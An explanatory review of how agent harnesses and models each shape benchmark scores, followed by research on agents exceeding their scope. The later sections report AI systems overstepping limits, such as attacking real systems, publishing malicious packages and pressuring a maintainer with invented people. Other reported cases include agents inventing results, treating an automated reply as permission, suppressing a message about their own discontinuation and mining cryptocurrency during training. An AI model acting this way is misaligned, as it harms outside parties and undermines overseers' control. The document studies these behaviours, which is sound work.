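Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. On average, harness variance (*HV*) was 7.8 times model variance (*MV*). But Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, which keeps *MV* small, and built harnesses to differ in ways they expected to matter, which makes *HV* large. The result shows that harness variance can be much larger than model variance, but they don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also count six cases in which two models swapped ranks between harnesses, but some of the margins are tiny. In the minimal harness, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are half a point apart, a difference of one attempt in 200.

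They say the thesis would be refuted if average *MV* were larger than average *HV* on long tasks among comparable models. But as they acknowledge, researchers use leaderboards to judge whether models are comparable, and leaderboard scores already depend on harnesses. A defender of the thesis could therefore answer any contrary result by saying that the models were not comparable.

Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by regression, a method that estimates how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. They used HAL results for 18 models. For an accuracy *p*, their starting equation is

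ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = benchmark effect + *b* ln(price) + error.

The left side stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. The benchmark effect allows for some benchmarks being harder than others, and the price term allows for some runs costing more. These two controls explained roughly half the variation (adjusted *R*² = 0.519). Adding an effect for each harness improved the fit more than adding one for each model instead. In the strongest cases, replacing the general harness with a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

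The researchers call this a first pass, and they had Claude Opus do the analysis under their direction. Their main worry is that most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell an effective harness from an easy benchmark, so they chose the stepwise method. They also warn that specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks and that the comparisons depend on using HAL's general harness as the baseline. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses a later version of the data with 29,923 runs, notes that HAL doesn't test every model in every harness or repeat the pairings evenly. The data therefore only partly separate the effects of model and harness.

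The controls raise two further problems. A specialist harness's effect has to fit only one benchmark, while a model's effect has to be the same on every benchmark where the model appears, so the harness effects can fit the data more flexibly. And since better models tend to cost more, the price term absorbs part of what a better model contributes. The regression is therefore evidence about accuracy at a given cost, and doesn't establish that harnesses matter more than models for accuracy itself.

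### Dividing the variation

When every model runs in every harness several times, the variation can be divided exactly. Wang, Zhao and Ding write the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as

*y*ₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ.

Here μ is the overall average. The model effect αₘ is how far a model's average over all harnesses lies from μ, and βₕ is the same for a harness over all models. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pairing's average after these are taken into account. It is positive when a model and harness do better together than their separate averages suggest. The last term, εₘₕᵣ, is the deviation of a single run. Squaring each term and adding the squares over all runs gives sums that account for the whole variation:

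SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_MH + SS_E.

The *harness share* is (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T. It combines the general effect of harnesses with the interaction.

Two invented cases show how to read it. In the first, models A and B run in harnesses X and Y, with no noise. A scores 70 in X and 66 in Y, and B scores 50 in X and 30 in Y. In the second, model C replaces B and scores 68 in X and 60 in Y.

| | A and B | A and C |
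|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54 | 66 |
| SS_T | 16² + 12² + 4² + 24² = 992 | 4² + 0² + 2² + 6² = 56 |
| SS_M | 784 | 16 |
| SS_H | 144 | 36 |
| SS_MH | 64 | 4 |
| Harness share | 208 / 992 = 21% | 40 / 56 = 71% |
| Average loss in moving from X to Y | 12 points | 6 points |

The harness share more than triples, to 71 per cent, although the average harness effect halves. The share rises because A and C are closer in ability than A and B, so the difference between models contributes less variation. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that harness Y reduces performance more in the second case.

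*MedicalHarness*, by Wang, Zhao and Ding, applied the method to 8,025 runs, in which five models each attempted 107 tasks three times in each of five harnesses. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation, the harness for 12, the interaction between them for 12 and reruns for 18. The harness share, which includes the interaction, was therefore 24 per cent. In searches through long patient histories, the harness share was 40 per cent. In data workflows, where agents seldom succeeded, reruns accounted for 40 per cent of the variation and the model for 36.

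The choice of models mattered here too. In the searches, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models with all five models included, but 1.45 times with only the three main models. A test of the Binding Constraint Thesis on these tasks would therefore give opposite results for the two sets of models.

The same formula applies to the scores in other studies. With only one score or average for each pairing of model and harness, noise can't be separated out and is mostly counted as interaction between the two. The harness shares in every row of this table except the first are therefore probably somewhat too high.

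| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction | Harness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and Ding, five models (a further 18% from reruns) | 58% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% | 97% |
| Li and colleagues, eight models | 44% | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| Liu and Han, seven models on the hard tasks | 96% | Under 1% | 4% | 4% |
| The same without Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 1% | 13% | 14% |

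Removing one strong model from Liu and Han's results triples the harness share, even though the other six models' scores stay the same. Much of the apparent conflict between the 97 and 4 per cent figures comes from which models and harnesses were chosen. The interaction between model and harness is larger than the general harness effect in three of the five rows, so comparing harnesses by their average performance often misses most of their effect.

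*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits separate effects for models and harnesses across many benchmarks. The best and worst models differ by 45 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 9. This is good evidence that models usually matter more when they vary widely in ability. But the fitted equation has no term for the interaction between model and harness, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another could appear to have no effect. The data also cover nine models but only four harnesses, and a larger group tends to have a wider range.

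The number of pairings with extreme results may also depend on what researchers count as a harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports gaps of up to 44 points for one model among 18 pairings of lightweight coding agents. Some of these configurations evidently don't work in a loop of repeated steps, and the paper compares the cost of those that do separately. Including those without a loop means that the comparison partly measures the loop's effect, while Liu and Han compared three programs that all have a loop.

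### What an agent score measures

A published agent score estimates *S*(*M*, *H*) for one model in one harness, on particular tasks and under particular limits. The score also depends on how the test is set up. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub in 71 per cent of runs. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. A score from the tests with web access would have reflected access to the answers as well as skill at repairing code.

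No general correction can turn such a score into one for the model alone. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from structured harnesses than the smaller Claude models did. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven harnesses, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a rank correlation of −0.73), but on another measure the two were barely related (+0.16).

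Someone choosing a model for an existing product should therefore test the candidates in that product's harness and repeat the runs. To measure the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing it in several harnesses and keeping the best result. That result may be partly luck, so the model should be run again in the best harness before anyone relies on the figure.

A low score is also weaker evidence about a model's capability than a high one. Astra's 99.9 per cent shows that the model can master these games when the software preserves its earlier work, so its 62.7 per cent doesn't mark the limit of its ability. GPT-5's 12 per cent in HAL's general harness may also understate what that model can do. A low score may come from a cut-off reply, a missing tool or history the model never received, and a test with a single harness can't rule these out.

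## Which parts of the harness do stronger models no longer need?

The agent loop was public and easy to copy long before agents could do much with it. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in such a loop. The user entered a name, a role and up to five goals, and the model split the work into sub-tasks, browsed the web and saved files without further instructions. AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub.

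Users soon found that it could repeat one sub-task endlessly and report invented facts. Developers blamed its poor record of what it had already done, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited context window. If they were right, a harness with better memory should have fixed much of the problem. If GPT-4 was too weak, the same loop should have started to work with a better model.

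### What went wrong in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, recorded such failures in detail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Their simplest harness was close to the ten-line program. It let GPT-4 run shell commands, write down its reasoning and return an answer. It saved long outputs to files and dropped the oldest steps when the context window was full. The prompt falsely stated that developers had fine-tuned GPT-4 to use this harness. A second harness let the model delegate sub-tasks to new copies of itself and to a web browser.

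Four agents, three with a version of GPT-4 and one with Claude, each attempted 12 tasks. They succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. All four found a password in a file system, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a rented server. When a model refused a task, a person edited its reply so that the model would continue, because the study tested capability rather than disposition.

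| Failure | Example | What a harness could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | More than half of one agent's failed tasks ended in repetition | Detected the repetition and stopped the run |
| Invented results | An agent made up the names and email addresses of a company's new employees | Checked the answer, if it had a way to |
| Misread errors | An agent concluded that valid login details were invalid | Very little, since the model had already received the error |
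| Poor delegation | An agent gave a copy of itself a task without the passwords it needed | Passed them on automatically |
| Self-interference | An agent ran a command to kill its own harness (the real one was on another machine) | Blocked the command |

A better harness could therefore have contained several of these failures, but stopping a loop doesn't help the model find another approach. The researchers also ran a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the released version, which OpenAI had trained further, in nearly the same harness. The released version completed a few more tasks, which is early evidence that the model also affects the results. It also had a longer context window, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the further training.

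### Newer models in a minimal harness

mini-SWE-agent, the small harness with only a shell, makes a better test because it has stayed much the same while the models changed. SWE-bench makes small fixes between versions but doesn't tune the set-up for higher scores. The loop's 100 or so lines aren't the whole program, which Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts at about 9,000.

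Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the percentage of tasks solved in this harness for each of dozens of models, with tasks grouped by how long people thought each repair would take a programmer.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0 | 84 | 65 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 83 | 67 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4 | 88 | 75 | 40 |
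| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 92 | 81 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 93 | 88 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, the score rose by 15 points on the shortest tasks and by 59 points on those of one to four hours. The last group has only 42 tasks, but the gain is far too large to be chance. The harness never had a planning stage, code editor or search tool, so the models must have done without these or used shell commands instead.

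These scores probably overstate the progress. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected some correct solutions, and models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so unless someone had since repaired the tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 problems with faulty ones. It may have learned the expected solutions from published code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports that 16 of the tasks don't run reliably on Epoch's systems.

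A repair can pass the tests and still not be acceptable work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of real projects reviewed repairs that had passed and said they would not merge many of them. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR still regards benchmarks as useful evidence.

### Time horizons

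METR's own measure covers longer work. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR tests an agent on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the probability is one half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small beside a rise of this size.

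METR changed harnesses for version 1.1, moving its tests from its own platform to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the new values were mostly within the earlier margins of error. METR left out some of the oldest models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, because they would have needed large changes to the way the harness handles tool calls. A harness therefore can't stay fixed over a long enough period, because the oldest models can't use one designed for much later models.

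METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product seemed to beat METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One default is a plain loop of action and result, and the other adds a second model call that gives advice before each action. This finding counts against a critical essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, which METR's chart leaves out. The essay could still be right about everyday use, where a product also has to find the right files and ask for permission at the right moments.

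The horizon estimates are also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that included the horizons of the leading models of 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that limit in 2026.

### From a special interface back to the shell

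In 2024 the evidence favoured a more elaborate harness. SWE-agent gave the model purpose-made commands for viewing, searching and editing code, and its developers found that this interface beat a plain shell. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental demonstration that redesigning the interface can substantially raise the same model's scores. According to the developers' timeline, the original SWE-agent solved 12.47 per cent of the full SWE-bench benchmark in March 2024. In July 2025 the same research group's mini-SWE-agent, which uses only a shell, scored 65 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they show only the direction of the change.

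Newer models have run in both harnesses. wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects published results, gives these percentages for early 2026:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 |
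| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 |

The special interface made almost no difference to the strongest model, but it also made none to Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scored lowest of the six models in SWE-agent. How much a model needs an interface probably depends on what it practised in training as well as on its general ability. The figures are second-hand, and the page doesn't give margins of error.

Live-SWE-agent also leaves tool design to the model. It starts with little more than a shell, and the model can write new tools while it works on a problem.

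### Removing one component at a time

SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent differ in several ways at once. To separate these, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with a fixed loop and three removable components:

- Planning. The model writes a plan before it acts and updates it with a special tool, and the harness adds the current plan to every prompt.
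- Tools. The model has tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages as well as a shell, or it has only the shell.
- Context management. The harness shortens the history in one of four ways, or it does nothing and the run fails when the context window overflows.

They tested three Nemotron-3 models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion weights, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. They ran each model on two benchmarks in 22 settings, for a total of 176 combinations. Twenty of the settings pair five ways of handling context with four window sizes. The other two are a test without planning and a test with only the shell. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the largest window, 128,000 tokens, and the fullest form of context management.

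| Model | SWE-bench Verified: everything | No planning | Shell only | Terminal-Bench: everything | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 43.8 |

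Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Without a plan, 68.6 per cent of its runs ended before it had edited any file, and the median run lasted 5 turns, compared with 40 with a plan. For the two strongest models, planning made no reliable difference to success but cut costs on SWE-bench Verified by about 30 per cent. Planning shortened the largest Nemotron's median run from 108 turns to 74, mainly because the model spent less time rechecking finished repairs. The experiment removed only the harness's plan, so a strong model could still plan in its own reasoning.

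The results for tools are harder to interpret. The largest Nemotron did better with only the shell and cost 53 per cent less on SWE-bench Verified. It wrote larger pieces of code at once, with a median largest edit of 54 lines instead of 18, and re-edited the same file less often. The smallest model did much worse, partly because it kept calling tools that it had learned to use in training but that this harness no longer offered, a problem that has little to do with skill at the command line. On Terminal-Bench, 66 per cent of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. A harness that returned an error and let the model try again might have recovered some of them.

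With all the tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 was as strong as the largest Nemotron, but it lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only the shell. A third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit. But when Vals AI tested the same model on the same benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, it solved 66.4 per cent, so it can evidently repair code through a shell. Something else in Fan and colleagues' shell-only version must have caused much of the loss, perhaps the prompt or the call format. They acknowledge that removing the tools also changed the instructions and took away automatic checks on edited files.

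Context management follows a different pattern. The table compares no management with the fullest form on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent solved.

| Context window (tokens) | Nemotron-3 30B: none | Managed | Nemotron-3 550B: none | Managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9.4 | 21.2 | 6.4 | 55.6 |
| 64,000 | 20.8 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 63.4 |
| 96,000 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 51.0 | 66.8 |
| 128,000 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 59.8 | 65.8 |

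With the smallest window, the large model gained 49 points and the small one 12. Even with the largest window, the large model gained 6 points and the small one almost none. The stronger model gained more because it kept working productively for longer, so an overflow more often interrupted a run that would have succeeded. A better model with the same window can therefore increase the need for this component.

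The fullest version already leaves part of the work to the model. It first replaces old tool results with short placeholders and, if that isn't enough, has the model summarise the oldest steps. It also stores the original results and gives the model a tool to retrieve them. The models hardly ever used this tool. In more than half of the 64 settings that offered it, no model ever called it, and success was no higher than when the harness discarded the old results.

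Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so most of the differences there could be due to chance, including the largest Nemotron's gain of 5.6 points with only the shell. They also tested planning and tools with just one form of context management. None of the four models is close to the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, so the results show a trend among mid-range models that may not hold for stronger ones.

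### Two smaller comparisons

Naresh Jain tested something similar on a single programming task and published the results on martinfowler.com. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent, reports his figures. Each agent had to build a service that takes orders and handles several kinds of failure correctly. Jain uses "harness" to mean an extra layer around a working coding agent, here formal specifications with examples and instructions for testing the code against them. A separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents had not seen.

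| Model | Accepted without the extra layer | Accepted with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For Sol, the extra layer used 10.5 times as many tokens and raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68, with no visible benefit. Luna with the layer cost about $0.27 per accepted run, less than Sol without it. Luna's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003 in an exact test). Sol's perfect scores are not conclusive, because an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time will still pass ten times out of ten in about one experiment in 18. Jain also tested only one task and added the specifications and the testing together, so we can't tell which of the two helped Luna. Luna's rejected attempts had all passed at least 144 of the 178 tests, so it could do most of the work but got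 small details wrong, such as the name of a setting.

The other comparison, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), uses data from the software company Ramp, which ran models in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. It compares the results for 13 models with their scores on a general index of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic harness than in its maker's, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.4 points lower and GPT-6 Luna 9.8 points lower.

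Stronger models tended to lose less, but the relationship isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.051), and ability accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation. Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, although they score 41 and 42 on the index. Several of the models come from the same companies, which may train them and design their harnesses in similar ways, so the 13 results aren't fully independent. The data suggest the same trend as Fan and colleagues' experiment but don't add much certainty.

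### What has to stay outside the model

Training can move planning and the choice of commands from the harness into the model's weights, because both consist of deciding what text to write next. Guo and colleagues call this *internalisation* and also apply the term to checking work and recovering from errors. The harness's other jobs don't consist of writing text, so a better model can reduce the need for them but can't do them.

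| Job | What the model can take over | What still needs other software |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dividing the task and judging when it is finished | Limits on steps, time and money |
| Using tools | Writing commands or scripts in place of special tools | A shell or other program to execute them |
| Managing context | Writing notes and summaries | Storing the history and fitting it into each prompt |
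| Checking | Choosing tests and interpreting their results | Running the tests, including any the model must not see |
| Permissions | Asking before a risky action | Blocking the action if nobody has approved it |

Permissions differ from the harness's other jobs because they must hold even when the model makes a bad choice. If a model writes a destructive command once in 100,000 steps, a company whose agents take a million steps a day can expect ten of these commands a day. A read-only disk would stop all of them. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects any path outside the project, blocks edits to files the model hasn't read, and sorts actions into those it allows, denies or refers to a person. Fan and colleagues kept these checks in every setting, so their study doesn't show what would happen without the checks.

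Commercial harnesses seem to be developing in line with this division. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. None of them searches code by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. The paper also compared the April and July versions of eight agents and found that rules about behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration settings, where software can enforce them instead of relying on the model to follow them.

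Miessler (2026) argues in *The Answer to the Harness Question* that harnesses should supply what the user wants and leave the method to the model. A model can't know a company's preferences from its weights, so that part of the harness will stay useful however good models become. Jain's specifications supply this kind of information, but Sol passed every test without them. Jain's original brief must have contained enough information for a strong model, and the specifications helped the weaker model use it. So even information about what the user wants may need less careful presentation as models improve.

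### Longer tasks

Guo and colleagues expect the harness to matter more as tasks get longer. They think reliable long work increasingly depends on software that coordinates several models, saves progress, checks intermediate results and recovers from failures. An agent that works for days will accumulate more text than any context window can hold, its containers may crash, and it has more chances to do something irreversible.

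Context management is the best evidence for this view, since the strongest Nemotron gained most from it. The mini-SWE-agent results are evidence against it, because the largest gains came on the longest tasks, even though no components were added. But those tasks would take a programmer a few hours at most, and Fan and colleagues stopped every run at 300 steps, so neither set of results covers work that lasts for days. Tests of such work are also hard to build. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. They depend on colleagues, changing requirements and systems outside the test, and an agent can reach these only through connections that someone has built.

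*Fragments* (2026), a column on Martin Fowler's website, declines to predict whether harnesses will become unnecessary, but says they are worth working on now because they save tokens and make weaker models useful. Jain's results support the claim about weaker models, but for Sol the extra layer used far more tokens. A developer who changes to a stronger model should retest the harness with parts removed, since a component the agent once needed may now only add cost.

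## Does the model act beyond what it was asked, or does its set-up make it?

A developer who removes parts of a harness as models improve still has to decide what the agent isn't allowed to do. That decision depends partly on the model's disposition, which success rates don't measure.

The user with the failing test asked only why it failed. An agent can go beyond such a question to different degrees:

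- It runs a further test that nobody requested. This changes nothing in the project, and most users would welcome it.
- It finds the same mistake in `invoices.py`, which the user never mentioned, and edits that file too. The user can undo the edit, but other code may depend on the old behaviour.
- It sends the code to an outside service for checking. Nobody can reverse this, and it may affect people who have never dealt with the agent.

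A request rarely lists everything the user would allow, so whether an action goes beyond it is partly a matter of judgement. An agent may do something unrelated to its task, or it may pursue the task by means the user wouldn't accept. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls the second *cheating* and defines it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

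Users report similar behaviour in everyday work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation, examined more than 18,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the Centre identified nearly 700 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or took covert or deceptive action. People are more likely to post a conversation that went wrong, so the figures don't show how often this happens. They also don't show how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from its set-up.

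### One set-up, seven models

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models the same kind of task in 122 runs, to compare two simulated computer networks. Each agent had to break into a network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

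| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's totals include ten runs, one of them by Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. If the two models had the same tendency and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 50 experiments (*p* = 0.02 in an exact test). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions.

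The zero for the other five models is also hard to interpret. Some of them may have lacked the skill for such an attack, in which case the zero is not evidence of whether they were inclined to attempt one.

The set-up contributed to the agents' behaviour. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents used such methods even when they had the instructions they needed. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

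Access made the attacks possible, but all seven models had it, so it can't explain why one model took nearly all of the actions. The faulty prompts could explain part of the gap if Mythos 5 received more of them than Sol did.

### Opposite results for the same two models

After this incident, AISI again switched off the filters and tested agents in a simulation, where they could not reach a live system. It looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target will install. The software was outside the scope of the agents' task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

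OpenAI got the opposite ranking from a test it based on a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model exceeds its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, reports rates of 48.2 per cent for Sol and 0.0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

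Differences in ability could explain some of AISI's result, because AISI counted completed attacks and Astra is the more capable model. But they can't explain why the more capable model stayed within bounds in OpenAI's test. Astra's training may have covered situations like OpenAI's test better than situations like AISI's. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI lists it among the limits of its evaluations. OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

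A single ranking of the two models by how often they overstep would therefore be misleading. Astra overstepped more often than the other model in one set-up and less often in the second, just as a harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Part of Astra's behaviour in AISI's test depended on a reply from the software. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The software automatically replied that Astra should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The tendency to ask came from the model, but the set-up included no person who could refuse. In a product that passes such questions to a person, the same model might carry out far fewer attacks.

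### Changing the instructions

AISI also rewrote the instructions in this test to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The explicit boundary therefore didn't eliminate these attacks, though the word "occasionally" suggests that it made them less frequent.

For a broader picture, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 simulated scenarios, most of them set in offices. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and it can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected more than 600,000 samples. For a chance *u* of unsanctioned action, they fitted an equation of the form

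ln(*u* / (1 − *u*)) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂.

Here *b* is the starting level for one model in one scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so a feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent.

Four features had the largest effects:

- whether the prompt gave the model a goal;
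- whether that goal or the model's values conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted;
- whether the prompt told it to avoid actions that people would disapprove of;
- whether the prompt told it to act independently or to consult people.

A threat to replace or restrict the AI, which features in many stories about dangerous machines, was not among the four.

All four features reach a model as text, so whoever writes the prompt can change the rate of unsanctioned action without changing the weights. A developer who tells an agent to work independently, to avoid being interrupted by its questions, may also make it more likely to take unsanctioned action. The models can still differ, because the equation allows each one its own starting level in each scenario.

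The study shows what makes such behaviour more or less frequent, not how common it is. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw none in the first versions of their scenarios, and they changed the scenarios until it appeared. That can bias a study towards the explanation its designers had in mind. They reduced this risk by testing each change on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The effects might still be larger or smaller for an agent that works in a shell for hours.

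### Editing the record of a run

Anthropic tested the influence of context on much longer runs after its own models attacked real systems. It found four such incidents that occurred during evaluations by an outside partner. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. For three of the incidents, Anthropic took the record of the run, changed some of the text at a chosen point and let the same model continue from there.

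Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that it had misjudged what it was allowed to do.

Claude Mythos 5 reacted differently. It had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

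An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. In most of Anthropic's reruns it kept attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance rather than because it reliably respects boundaries.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 showed the same kind of behaviour about 30 per cent of the time. Only the model changed, so the difference in rates within the simulation can be attributed to the model. However, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real systems.

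Neither the prompts nor the weights alone could have produced the real incidents. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also calculates that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. The lack of these restrictions helps explain how the incidents were possible, but it doesn't excuse the models' choices.

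### Unrequested action during training

The agents in these tests were still trying to complete the tasks people had set. *Let It Flow* reports a stranger case from the training of a model called ROME. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, all coming from the servers that trained the model. ROME's developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code.

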